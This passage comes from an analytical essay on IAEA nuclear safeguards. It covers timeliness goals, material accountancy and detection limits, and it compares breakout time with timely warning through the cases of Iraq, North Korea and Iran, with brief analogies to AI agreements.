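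The IAEA could instead estimate how long each state would really need, and it now does consider a state's technical capabilities when it sets priorities there. But Kim, Renda and Cojazzi (2016) reviewed the proposed methods and the historical evidence, and concluded that estimates of how long a state would take to complete a path can be very uncertain and subject to bias. Treating states differently is also politically sensitive. *Lexical History of the State level Concept* (2021), from the Vienna research centre VCDNP, describes how discussions of planning for individual states became tense after disagreements came to light in 2012. The IAEA replied in 2014 that it would use only six factors, all based on facts about the state, and would leave out political considerations.

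The IAEA has since tried to make these assessments more uniform. *PATHFINDER* (Vincze, Mesojedec and colleagues, 2026) describes a software tool that the IAEA's evaluation groups can use to analyse a state's possible paths in a standard way. This should make the results more consistent, but it cannot supply missing facts about a secret plant.

For an unprepared state, the common estimates are too short, which leads to unnecessary inspection. An estimate made for an individual state might be too long, in which case inspectors could arrive after the state had finished the components. It therefore seems sensible to start from the common estimates and allow more time only where there is good evidence that a state lacks the necessary plants. The IAEA took a similar position in 2014. It planned to keep the Safeguards Criteria as the main basis for its work at declared facilities in NPT states where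 it had not yet concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use.

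## From conversion time to inspection schedule

The IAEA turns conversion times into an inspection schedule by setting timeliness goals. A timeliness goal is the target interval within which inspectors should detect an abrupt diversion of one significant quantity (SQ). In its 2001 glossary, the IAEA gives three goals:

- one month for unirradiated direct-use material, such as separated plutonium
- three months for irradiated direct-use material, such as the plutonium in spent fuel
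- one year for indirect-use material, such as low-enriched uranium

In the 2022 edition, the IAEA's entry on the timeliness component of inspections mentions only "periodic activities" and gives no figures. Under the 2001 goals, inspectors normally have to check a store holding at least one SQ of separated plutonium about once a month.

The goals compare with the conversion times as follows:

| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
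|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium (HEU), as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, in unirradiated compounds and mixtures | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Indirect-use material | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Each goal is at least as long as the upper end of the matching conversion time, and the goal for metal is three to four times the conversion time. If a state took plutonium metal the day after a monthly check, it could finish the components about three weeks before the inspectors came back. With irradiated fuel, a state working at the fast end of the range would finish in one month, two months before the next check.

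To be sure of detecting a diversion before conversion ends, inspectors need to check at intervals shorter than the conversion time, with enough time left to evaluate what they find. This condition is not specific to nuclear material. If the AI conversion time were eight weeks, checking every eight weeks would be too infrequent, because a developer could start the day after one check and leave inspectors only a day after the next to evaluate their findings.

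### Is one month too long?

Cochran accepts the IAEA's conversion time for metal but finds it "puzzling" that the detection goal is so much longer. He would set each goal at the lower end of the conversion time. Applied to the IAEA's ranges, his rule would require weekly checks of unirradiated direct-use material, monthly checks of irradiated material and quarterly checks of the rest, three to four times as many as now. Even so, he doubts that more frequent checks would be enough, and would not let states without nuclear weapons hold an SQ of unirradiated direct-use material.

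The usual defence of the present goals is cost. *How Well Will the IAEA Be Able To Safeguard More Nuclear Materials* (Roberts 2012) reports that the number of SQs under safeguards grew fivefold between 1987 and 2010, while the number of days inspectors worked stayed roughly constant. United Nations policy keeps the IAEA's budget close to zero real growth, so weekly checks of plutonium would probably mean fewer inspections elsewhere. The budget limit explains why the IAEA has not adopted shorter goals, but it does not make a month short enough.

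The gap is smaller at facilities with large amounts of plutonium or HEU, where INFCIRC/153 allows enough inspection that inspectors may in practice be there continuously. But in a 2015 issue of the *Journal of Nuclear Materials Management*, Eric Smith and colleagues wrote that limits on staff and money rule out a continuous presence at enrichment plants, and proposed unattended measuring stations.

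Cameras and seals also cover the time between visits. A camera records movements in a storage hall, and a seal reveals whether somebody has opened a container. If both are in order, inspectors need not remeasure everything, which makes monthly checks practical. But a seal does not raise an alarm by itself, and inspectors see a camera's pictures only when they visit, unless the camera transmits them. The IAEA can use remote transmission only where the state permits it.

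Seals and cameras also have gaps. In the same INMM issue, the safeguards consultant Jonathan Sanborn suggests writing out the reasoning behind each safeguards measure as a proof and then looking for steps that might fail. For example, if inspectors have sealed every container in a store, a thief must either remove a container, which changes the count, or take material out of one, which should disturb the seal. The proof fails if the thief replaces a container with a dummy or gets into one without touching the seal, so inspectors still have to measure some of the contents.

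Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014) point out in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* that cameras and seals cannot monitor many parts of a reprocessing plant because it has so many pipes, valves, pumps and tanks.

Another defence is that inspections can deter a government without being certain to catch it in time. INFCIRC/153 allows the IAEA to make some routine inspections without notice, and unpredictable visits reduce the advantage of diverting material just after one. Suppose inspectors make twelve visits a year. If the visits are evenly spaced, a state that diverts metal the day after one will not face another within ten days, but is certain to face one within a month. If the visits fall on random days, the chance of a visit is about 28 percent within ten days and 63 percent within a month. Random timing gives some protection against fast conversion without adding visits,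 but it also leaves some intervals longer than the goal.

Roberts adds that the risk of detection deters a government only if it expects serious consequences, which the IAEA does not control. Random visits and remote monitoring still seem a better answer to Cochran than pointing to cost, because they reduce the problem he identified.

### Abrupt and protracted diversion

Frequent checks do little against a patient state. Suppose a state removes 700 grams of plutonium a month from a fuel plant. No monthly check would find anything close to an SQ missing, but after a year the state would have 8.4 kg, slightly more than one SQ.

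This is why the inspection goal for a facility has a quantity component as well as a timeliness component. The timeliness component's periodic checks are meant to detect abrupt diversion. The quantity component also covers protracted diversion, in which a state takes an SQ in small amounts over a material balance period, usually about a year.

The two components need different kinds of inspection. A periodic check does not have to cover all the material in a plant. At the end of the balance period, the operator takes stock of everything, the inspectors verify the result, and both compare it with the books. The difference is the material unaccounted for (MUF):

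MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

If a plant starts with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 1,000 kg and ships 985 kg, it should have 215 kg left. If the operator finds only 212 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 3 kg. In a store of separate, countable items the MUF should be zero, and any other result calls for an investigation. In a plant that handles powders or solutions, some MUF is normal because no measurement is exact and material sticks to the equipment.

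Heinonen (2017), a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, explains in *A return to transparent safeguards reporting* that the IAEA gives the quantity component more weight in its overall evaluation because it matters more for concluding that nobody has diverted material. This priority makes sense for an annual report on whether states have kept their promises, but less so for early warning, since the annual balance may reveal a loss months after the state has finished the weapon components.

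A balanced account does not always prove that nothing is missing, either. Sanborn gives an example with two plants, one that purifies uranium and one that makes it into fuel. Inspectors verify the stock of the purification plant in April and that of the fuel plant in September. The state could then hide a diversion as follows:

1. In January, it diverts uranium from the purification plant.
2. In February, the fuel plant reports that it has used the same amount of uranium, but secretly sends it back to the purification plant.
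3. In April, inspectors find nothing missing at the purification plant.
4. In June, the state secretly moves the same amount to the fuel plant, where inspectors find nothing missing in September.

The state can repeat this every year, and the MUF will still be zero at both plants. Inspectors could stop it by verifying both stocks at the same time, or by monitoring what the fuel plant actually puts into its process. Coordinating inspections across sites can therefore matter as much as how often they take place.

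### How many items to measure

Inspectors rarely measure every item in a store. They group similar items together, choose some at random, and measure enough of them to have a specified chance of finding a diversion. The IAEA's basic formula for the size of the sample is

n = N(1 − β<sup>1/d</sup>)

where N is the number of items in the group and β is the acceptable chance of missing the diversion. The remaining term, d, is the smallest number of items that a state would have to empty to obtain the amount inspectors are looking for.

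The formula is an approximation. If inspectors choose n of N items, they leave out any one emptied item with probability 1 − n/N, and all d emptied items with a probability of roughly (1 − n/N)<sup>d</sup>. Setting the second probability equal to β and solving for n gives the formula.

Suppose a store contains 100 items with 2 kg of plutonium each, and inspectors want a 90 percent chance of detecting the loss of 8 kg, so β = 0.1. A state would have to empty four items to take that much, so d = 4. The fourth root of 0.1 is about 0.562, which gives n = 43.8, so inspectors have to measure 44 items.

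The IAEA commonly uses detection probabilities of 20, 50 and 90 percent, which it calls low, medium and high. For the same store, the work increases as follows:

| Chance of detecting the loss of 8 kg | Items to measure out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 20% | 6 |
| 50% | 16 |
| 90% | 44 |

A low detection probability may still deter governments, since few would want to run a one in five risk of exposure every month. It is much less useful for assuring other states that nothing has happened.

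The amount of material in each item also matters. If each of the 100 items held 8 kg, a state would need to empty only one, and inspectors would have to measure 90 of them for a 90 percent chance of finding it. If each held half a kilogram, the state would have to empty 16, and inspectors would need to measure only 14 for the same chance of finding at least one.

All these figures depend on inspectors recognising an emptied item whenever they measure one. A state could instead take 80 grams from each of the 100 items that hold 2 kg. Every item in the sample would be short, but only by 4 percent, and a quick test might not detect that. The IAEA therefore divides its samples among several methods, from simple tests for empty items to precise laboratory analysis for small shortfalls. A large enough sample can make up for not measuring every item, but not for using an instrument too imprecise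 to detect the shortfall.

### The limit set by measurement error

At plants that handle plutonium as powder or solution, measurement error limits how small a loss inspectors can detect. Suppose inspectors accept false alarms in 5 percent of balances and want to catch a real loss 95 percent of the time. If the error is normally distributed, they should raise the alarm when the MUF exceeds 1.645 standard deviations. For the MUF to exceed that threshold 95 percent of the time, the real loss has to be 1.645 standard deviations above it. The smallest loss they can reliably detect is therefore 3.29 standard deviations.

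For plutonium reprocessing, the IAEA expects measurement error to have a standard deviation of 1 percent of the amount processed. At a plant that handles 1,000 kg of plutonium a year, that is 10 kg, so the smallest reliably detectable loss is about 33 kg, or four SQs. The chance of detecting the loss of a single SQ is about 20 percent. To raise that chance to 95 percent, the plant would need a standard deviation of about 2.4 kg, or 0.24 percent of the amount processed.

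According to the IAEA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022), the 1 percent figure comes from standards that the agency established in the 1970s and has never revised. The IAEA still considers these standards usable as limits, but they reflect what plants could achieve decades ago. Better measurement has not solved the problem. Kuperman and colleagues quote a former head of the IAEA's safeguards project at Rokkasho, a large Japanese reprocessing plant, who acknowledged in 2006 that an uncertainty of 0.7 to 0.8 percent would still be far from sufficient to detect the loss of one SQ. Even at 0.7 percent, the smallest detectable loss at the 1,000 kg plant would be 23 kg, nearly three SQs.

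The problem is worse at larger plants. For a plant that reprocesses 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, Kuperman and colleagues put the detectable loss at 246 kg of plutonium, more than 30 SQs. By the same arithmetic, inspectors relying on the annual balance would have about a 6 percent chance of detecting the loss of one SQ, barely more than their chance of a false alarm.

SAGSI, the IAEA's advisory group, had recommended a detection probability of at least 90 to 95 percent for one SQ, with less than 5 percent false alarms. The IAEA acknowledged that it could not meet this standard and adopted a weaker one based on what its methods could detect. Kuperman and colleagues object that the agency lowered the standard to fit the safeguards. The weaker standard is a more honest basis for planning because inspectors can meet it, but meeting it no longer means that they would probably notice the loss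 of enough plutonium for a weapon.

Drawing up balances more often, which the IAEA calls near-real-time accountancy, can improve detection. If the 1,000 kg plant closed its accounts every month, each balance would cover about 83 kg. With an error of 1 percent, the smallest detectable loss in a month would be less than 3 kg, not counting the error in measuring the material still inside the equipment.

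More frequent balances help less against a slow diversion. Random errors partly cancel out over twelve months, but a systematic error, such as a scale that always reads slightly low, is the same in every balance. Frequent balances are also difficult to carry out, because a full stocktaking at a large plant takes about a week. The operator therefore has to estimate the material inside the equipment while the plant is running, and these estimates have their own errors.

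Such uncertainty can last a long time, as it did at the Plutonium Fuel Production Facility in Tokai, Japan. The plant, which makes reactor fuel from mixed plutonium and uranium oxides, started operating in 1988. Operators soon noticed plutonium sticking inside the gloveboxes, the sealed enclosures in which they handle it. They installed a system to measure this residue in place, but the measurements were imprecise, which contributed to an overall uncertainty of about 15 percent.

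By 1994, the MUF had reached about 69 kg. Even if all of it was residue, a 15 percent measurement error would be about 10 kg, so the IAEA could not rule out with 95 percent confidence that somebody had diverted an SQ. It asked the operator to cut open the gloveboxes and measure the residue directly. The operator resisted until an advocacy group in Washington made the discrepancy public, then spent $100 million on clean-up and new equipment. In November 1996, it reported that the discrepancy was below 10 kg, though still at least one SQ.

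The IAEA has never accused Japan of intending to divert material, and residue is a plausible explanation for the discrepancy. But the timeliness goal for this material is one month, and resolving most of the discrepancy took more than two years from the disclosure. A timeliness goal sets when inspectors look but does not guarantee that they can interpret what they find.

A leak discovered in 2005 at Britain's THORP reprocessing plant at Sellafield tested how quickly accounting would reveal a real loss. A broken pipe had leaked solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium. The leak had gone unnoticed for some eight months, although the European inspectorate responsible for the plant had the same one-month criterion as the IAEA. The accounting staff noticed an anomaly before the plant's safety detectors revealed anything, so the accounts were of some use, but they were far too slow for a warning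 system.

### Planning for the whole state

Checks at declared plants cannot reveal a programme that uses only secret plants. Roberts found that the IAEA appeared to have formally met its timeliness goals in Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Libya while all four governments pursued illegal nuclear work. Inspectors detected the violations only in North Korea.

Since the 1990s, the IAEA has moved towards planning safeguards for each state as a whole. If a state has both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol, the IAEA can draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the state remains in peaceful activities. It can then reduce inspections at some of the state's declared facilities, an arrangement known as integrated safeguards. The IAEA first drew the broader conclusion in 1999, and by 2010 it was applying integrated safeguards in 47 states.

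Checking less often is reasonable if the broader conclusion is correct, because a state without a secret plant would first have to build one. The IAEA can use the effort it saves to look for signs of construction.

The IAEA now bases these plans on acquisition path analysis, a structured study of the paths open to each state. Clemens Listner and colleagues describe a formal version in the INMM journal. They draw a network in which the points are forms of material and the links are processes that turn one form into another. A state can move along a link by diverting declared material, misusing a declared plant, importing material secretly, or using a secret plant. If the state has no declared enrichment plant, the analyst removes the option of misusing one but always keeps the option of a secret one.

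The analyst then ranks the paths, and the IAEA sets objectives for detecting steps along them. An objective can have a performance target, such as a required probability of detecting the diversion of one SQ within a certain period. Planners choose the type, frequency and thoroughness of inspections to meet the target. The interval between visits therefore depends on both the material and the state's possible paths.

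Listner and colleagues add a game-theoretic analysis in which the state chooses whether and how to cheat and the inspectorate chooses what to check. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing only its own. The method needs an estimate of how likely inspectors are to detect each step, which Listner and colleagues found hard to determine because it has to cover secret plants as well as declared ones. The ranking looks more precise than the evidence behind it, but writing down the assumptions at least lets others dispute them.

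Kuperman and colleagues doubt that integrated safeguards can replace strict accounting at each plant. Fewer inspections are safe only if the IAEA can find every secret plant in the country and the state cannot send diverted material to another country for processing. They question both assumptions. Roberts worries that a state could cooperate until the IAEA reduced its inspections and then start diverting material. The IAEA can withdraw its conclusion if it finds new evidence, but with fewer inspections it may take longer to find any.

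### Judging performance from outside

State-level planning has also made it harder for outsiders to tell how well safeguards work. The IAEA's annual implementation report for 2000, whose figures Heinonen reproduces, listed how often inspectors had met the quantity and timeliness components at each type of facility. Inspectors fully met the timeliness goals at 85 percent of the 276 facilities with direct-use material and partly met them at another 7 percent. Partial success meant, among other things, completing the required checks in more than 70 percent of the intervals, which for monthly checks is at least nine out of twelve.

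These figures are better than critics suggested. Cochran wrote in 2005 that inspections were less frequent than the goals required, and Roberts wrote that the IAEA "rarely met the goals". A shortfall at 15 percent of facilities is consistent with Cochran's statement but not, at least for 2000, with Roberts's.

By 2010, the IAEA no longer reported the quantity and timeliness components separately or gave figures for direct-use material. It reported only the number of facilities where inspectors had met their objectives. The report for 2015 had no information on goal attainment, according to Heinonen, although the internal guidelines still required minimum goals for both components.

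The later reports do show how much work inspectors did. In states with integrated safeguards, the number of power reactors rose from 186 in 2010 to 217 in 2015, while the days inspectors spent at them fell from 1,523 to 1,136. This could mean the IAEA had become more efficient or was checking less than it should. An outsider cannot tell which without knowing whether inspectors met their goals.

The older figures also had a serious weakness. They measured whether inspectors had completed the planned checks, so a state with a secret programme could score perfectly. Roberts nevertheless considers clear standards necessary, and warned in 2012 that the criteria for judging whole states were still rudimentary and would be hard to apply fairly to very different countries. The IAEA has to keep some details confidential, but it published totals for 2000 without naming the facilities or countries that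 fell short, so confidentiality alone does not seem a good reason to have stopped publishing them.

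## Breakout time and timely warning: whether detection leaves time to act

An inspectorate can meet all its timeliness goals and still leave governments too little time to stop a weapon. Detection is timely if inspectors learn of a diversion before the state has finished the weapon components, but that may be too late for a timely warning, which has to come while other governments can still act.

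### Timely warning in American law

In the *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978*, the US Congress treated detection and response as separate tasks. It wanted IAEA safeguards to ensure timely detection of a possible diversion, timely dissemination of the information, and timely implementation of "internationally agreed procedures" afterwards. Inspectors can detect a diversion, but governments have to agree on the procedures. Congress also directed the United States to negotiate common sanctions for violations.

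The phrase "timely warning" comes from the Act's rules on plutonium. Countries that use American reactors or fuel generally need US consent before they reprocess the spent fuel. Before consenting to reprocessing in a new plant, or to the transfer of more than 500 grams of the resulting plutonium to a state without nuclear weapons, the Secretary of Energy must give "foremost consideration" to whether the conditions will ensure "timely warning to the United States of any diversion". The warning must come "well in advance" of the time when the state could turn the material into a nuclear explosive device. The clause is still in the U.S. Code, under *Subsequent arrangements*.

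Unlike the IAEA's standard, this one requires the warning to reach the US government, so it could come from American intelligence as well as from inspectors. The warning also has to come well before the deadline, whereas the IAEA's detection time only has to roughly match the conversion time. Congress did not say how many weeks "well in advance" means.

The IAEA estimates a conversion time of one to three weeks for plutonium compounds, so it is hard to see how any warning about separated plutonium could come well in advance. Under a strict reading of the clause, the United States could hardly ever consent to a new reprocessing plant in a state without nuclear weapons. But the clause makes timely warning a foremost consideration, which is weaker than an absolute condition, and successive administrations read it more permissively. GAO, the congressional audit office, told Senator John Glenn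 that the executive branch's interpretation was legally permissible, but saw reason to scrutinize advance approvals carefully when they involved reprocessing in a state without nuclear weapons.

Glenn, a main sponsor of the Act, had said that no part of it mattered more for preventing proliferation than the timely warning standard. *U.S. Law, Advance Consents for Reprocessing and the "Timely Warning" Standard* (Greenberg, 2019) describes how the executive branch dismantled the restrictions over the next two decades by giving long-term consent in advance, notably to Japan and to Euratom, the European atomic energy community. Greenberg doubts that a court would now overturn the policy, but argues that officials have to apply the standard periodically because technology and political conditions change. An official who can judge the risk of reprocessing this year can't judge what it will be in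 30 years. This argument seems right, because the chance to respond depends on political circumstances, which can change quickly.

Experts also confuse the two ideas. In *Falling Behind*, Sokolski (2008) defines timely detection in one recommendation as detection that leaves states enough time to intervene, and in the next as detection before a diversion is complete. Detecting a diversion the day before it is complete would meet only the second, weaker definition.

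### How much time a response needs

The condition for a useful warning is

I + E + R < T

where I is the longest interval between checks, E is the time inspectors need to evaluate what they find, R is the time governments need to decide on a response and carry it out, and T is the time the state needs to get from the diversion to the weapon. The response window is the part of T that remains after checking and evaluation, or T − I − E.

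Suppose a state needs 20 weeks to break out, and inspectors check every four weeks and take three weeks to rule out an innocent explanation. Governments then have at least 13 weeks to act. If the state needs only six weeks, it could finish a week before the inspectors are sure anything is wrong.

By this test, the IAEA's standard timeliness goals guarantee no response window, since none is shorter than the corresponding conversion time. Governments could count only on the time it takes to assemble a weapon. Most states would need longer than the IAEA assumes, but a warning system that depends on this is not very reassuring.

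Evaluation can also take up much of the available time. At the Tokai fuel plant in Japan, explaining most of the missing plutonium took years. Sokolski adds that the IAEA left some cameras unattended for 90 days or more and could not tell from Vienna whether they were switched on.

The remaining term, R, depends on the kind of response. Governments can order a military strike within days, while sanctions may take years to change a state's policy, if they change it at all. The IAEA's Board reported Iran to the UN Security Council in 2006. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) recounts that the Council first ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities, then passed a series of sanctions resolutions when Iran refused. The agreement that suspended the sanctions came nine years after the referral. A response this slow could help only because Iran was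 not building a weapon as fast as it could. If the response window is a few weeks, governments that want to stop a determined state may have few options except force.

### Breakout time and the 2015 agreement with Iran

Breakout time is the time an actor would need to obtain a forbidden item after deciding to, given its current stocks and capacity. For a state with enrichment plants, US officials usually count the time needed to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon. They leave out the time needed to turn the uranium into metal components and assemble a device.

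In simplified form,

breakout time = remaining enrichment work ÷ enrichment capacity

Suppose a state needs 100 units of work to make the material for one weapon from natural uranium, and its centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) do five units a month. Its breakout time is 20 months. If it already has enough low-enriched uranium to save 40 units, its breakout time falls to 12 months. If it also doubles its number of centrifuges, the time falls to six months.

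Negotiators can therefore lengthen breakout time by limiting what a state has. In the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action of 14 July 2015, Iran accepted limits on its enrichment programme from China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States in exchange for relief from sanctions. American officials estimated Iran's breakout time before the agreement at two to three months. They wanted to extend it to at least a year for at least ten years, a design that some proposals for AI agreements have borrowed. Three limits did most of the work:

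| What the agreement limited | Limit | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Stock of enriched uranium | 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges process | 15 years |
| Enrichment level | 3.67% uranium-235 | 15 years |
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | 5,060 of the oldest type | 10 years |

The limits on stock and enrichment level left Iran with a lot of enrichment to do before it had enough material for a weapon, and the limit on centrifuges slowed the rate at which it could do it. At 3.67 percent, 300 kg of the compound contains about 7.4 kg of uranium-235, or a tenth of a significant quantity (SQ). Iran could not have made enough material for a weapon from its permitted stock alone, however many centrifuges it ran. It would have had to enrich much more natural uranium first.

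The agreement also shortened the other terms in the condition. Inspectors could visit the enrichment plant at Natanz daily, so they would probably have noticed a breakout there within days. If Iran refused access to a suspected secret site, a dispute procedure was supposed to resolve it within 24 days. A complaint about a serious violation could bring back the UN sanctions in about 65 days, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto their return. Even if both procedures ran one after the other for their full length, they would have taken about 89 days, leaving about nine months of the year for evaluation and for the response to take effect.

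Negotiators can choose a target breakout time and work backwards to the limits needed to achieve it. They have to keep recalculating breakout time, because it changes whenever the state accumulates more material or installs better machines. They cannot set conversion time in the same way. Even if they ban separated plutonium, they cannot make it slower to convert.

The one-year estimate applied to declared plants. A state with a secret plant and undeclared uranium could take longer than a year to break out without being detected. To make this harder, the agreement let inspectors monitor uranium production and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. The one-year breakout time was also temporary. President Obama acknowledged in April 2015 that it might shrink almost to zero by the agreement's last years, when Iran could use more advanced centrifuges.

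The buffer disappeared much sooner. The United States left the agreement in May 2018, and Iran began exceeding its limits in July 2019. Iran started enriching uranium to 60 percent in April 2021. In July 2024, Secretary of State Antony Blinken estimated the breakout time at one or two weeks. Iran had announced many of these steps and inspectors had reported on its growing stock, so governments had years of warning, but they could not agree on how to restore the buffer.

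### Iraq, 1990–91: too long between checks

Iraq had research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, fuelled by highly enriched uranium (HEU) from the Soviet Union and France. The fuel was under safeguards, and inspectors checked it about every six months. After Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, it started a crash programme to recover the uranium from the fuel and build one weapon by about April 1991.

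Inspectors came in November 1990 and found all the fuel in place, because Iraq had not yet diverted any. It was still preparing the equipment to process the fuel, and could have begun well before the next inspection in the spring. The bombing of Iraq that started on 17 January 1991 stopped the work. Inspectors later accounted for the fuel, and the last of the HEU left the country in February 1994. The world learned of the plan only in August 1995, after Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapon programmes, defected.

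The interval between inspections alone was longer than the conversion time. Even for irradiated fuel, the IAEA's upper estimate of conversion time is three months, half that interval. The monthly goal did not apply, because it requires at least one significant quantity (SQ) of unirradiated material and the fresh fuel at Tuwaitha contained less. Together, the fresh and irradiated fuel were roughly enough for a weapon, which an inspectorate can overlook if it judges each batch separately.

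Iraq prepared the processing equipment before touching the safeguarded material, much as the IAEA's planning assumptions would suggest. Its weapon design was unfinished, however, and it probably would have missed its deadline. The delay would have given other governments more time, but they could not have used it without knowing about the plan.

Inspectors' access was also too narrow. They went to the places Iraq had declared, although Tuwaitha also housed secret nuclear work. Iraq's large undeclared enrichment programme was discovered only in 1991, when inspectors had much wider powers under the ceasefire. Coalition governments went to war over Kuwait, so the end of the crash programme is weak evidence of how well they would have responded to a nuclear warning.

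### North Korea: early detection and a slow response

North Korea's safeguards agreement entered into force in April 1992. Within months, inspectors concluded from their samples that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. In February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it gave the three months' notice that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires for withdrawal. It suspended the notice in June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect.

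Detection had worked, but inspectors lacked the access they needed to establish how much plutonium North Korea had separated. Governments then had time to negotiate. Under an October 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea froze its reactor and reprocessing plant at Yongbyon, and inspectors stayed to monitor the freeze. About 8,000 spent fuel rods, containing roughly three SQs of plutonium, remained in storage there.

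The agreement collapsed late in 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of a secret enrichment programme:

| Date | Event | Time since the first seals were broken |
|---|---|---|
| 21 December 2002 | North Korea starts breaking seals and disabling cameras | – |
| 31 December 2002 | The last inspectors leave on North Korea's orders | 10 days |
| 10 January 2003 | North Korea announces its withdrawal from the NPT | 20 days |
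| 12 February 2003 | The IAEA's Board reports the case to the Security Council | 53 days |
| End of June 2003 | North Korea finishes reprocessing the rods, by its own account | About 6 months |
| 9 October 2006 | North Korea tests a nuclear device | Almost 4 years |
| 14 October 2006 | The Security Council imposes sanctions over the test | Almost 4 years |

Breaking the seals was close to the unmistakable danger signal that the Acheson-Lilienthal report had called for in 1946. The IAEA did not need a monthly check to notice it and reported it almost immediately, so I and E were effectively zero.

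Governments still did not stop the reprocessing. The Board took more than seven weeks to report the case, longer than the lower end of the IAEA's conversion time for irradiated fuel. The Security Council discussed it in April 2003 without adopting a resolution. China opposed sanctions, the United States was at war in Iraq, and a strike on Yongbyon would have risked retaliation against Seoul. By the time talks among six countries began in August, North Korea claimed it had already separated the plutonium.

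Faster inspections could not have helped after December 2002. Agreeing on a response beforehand might have helped, although the reasons for hesitating would have been just as strong. The NPT's withdrawal clause is another weakness, since a state can acquire nuclear technology as a member and then leave on three months' notice. North Korea claimed it needed to give only one more day's notice because it had already served the rest in 1993.

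### Iran since June 2025: no access

On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, citing Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. Inspectors stopped work when the attacks began and left the country by the end of the month. On 2 July, Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA.

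In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the IAEA estimates how much enriched uranium Iran had in the form of uranium hexafluoride on 13 June 2025. The last two columns below assume that each batch was at the top of its enrichment range:

| Enrichment | Uranium | Uranium-235 | Significant quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2% | 2,391.1 kg | 47.8 kg | 0.6 |
| Up to 5% | 6,024.4 kg | 301.2 kg | 4.0 |
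| Up to 20% | 184.1 kg | 36.8 kg | 0.5 or 1.5 |
| Up to 60% | 440.9 kg | 264.5 kg | 10.6 |

The 60 percent material makes up less than 5 percent of the uranium in the table but contains most of the SQs. It holds 264.5 kg of uranium-235, which is 10.6 SQs at 25 kg per SQ of HEU. This agrees with the figure of about ten weapons that the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, gave the Associated Press. The batch enriched to up to 20 percent counts as about half an SQ if it is just below 20 percent and 1.5 SQs if it is at 20 percent.

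The estimate was fairly solid when the IAEA made it, because inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg and the remaining 8 kg is only about a fifth of an SQ. What has happened since then is uncertain.

According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the agency wrote to Iran on 30 July 2025 to remind it that the timeliness goal for one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium is one month, and that a check of the stock was therefore overdue. The IAEA evidently still uses the monthly figure, although its 2022 glossary does not mention it.

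On 13 November 2026, 17 months after the attacks began, the Associated Press reported in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) that the IAEA still could not verify the stock. Inspectors should have checked it about 17 times in that period. Seventeen months is about 25 times the upper end of the conversion time for an unirradiated HEU compound. If Iran had wanted to convert part of the stock and had the necessary plant, it would have had ample time to do so while the stock went unchecked.

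There is no public evidence that Iran has done so, and Iran denies seeking a weapon. According to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*, the IAEA and Western governments believe that most of the material is still intact. But the IAEA wrote in its November report that it "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion", as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News's *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. The timeliness goal is meant to keep such uncertainty from lasting.

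Satellite images cannot replace access to a site. In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that it had seen regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent. The IAEA could not tell from the images what the vehicles carried. It asked to inspect the tunnels, and Iran refused.

The agency also cannot estimate Iran's breakout time with any confidence, because it knows neither the current uranium stock nor the enrichment capacity. It has had no access to Iran's centrifuge workshops since February 2021. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, but Iran had declared another at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, when the bombing started. Reuters reported in *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026)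 that the IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Uranium enriched to 60 percent counts as direct-use material, so the IAEA's short conversion time applies even if Iran cannot enrich it further.

The two sides disagree about why inspections have not resumed. Iran and the IAEA agreed on inspection procedures in Cairo in September 2025, but Iran ended the arrangement on 20 November, the day the Board adopted a resolution demanding more information. Iran argues that it cannot allow normal inspections while the United States threatens further attacks, and that safe access to bombed sites is impossible. It also objects to an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and fears that others could misuse what inspectors learn. These concerns have some basis, since the United States and Israel attacked again on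 28 February 2026, but they do not explain why Iran has not submitted the report on its uranium's whereabouts that its safeguards agreement requires. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany told the Board on 19 November that there is no technical reason why inspectors cannot return.

The diplomatic response has been slow and will probably have little effect. The Board did not report Iran to the Security Council until 9 September 2026, almost 15 months after it found non-compliance. It voted 23 to 3, with Russia and China against. ABC News, in *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026), considered new sanctions unlikely because both countries can veto them. The older UN sanctions had already returned in September 2025 through a procedure in the 2015 agreement designed to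 get around a veto, but this did not bring the inspectors back.

The military response was fast and probably reduced Iran's capacity to enrich uranium, which may have lengthened its breakout time (T in the condition above). But it also led to the end of nearly all inspections, so I has been growing ever since, and any future warning is likely to come later or not at all.

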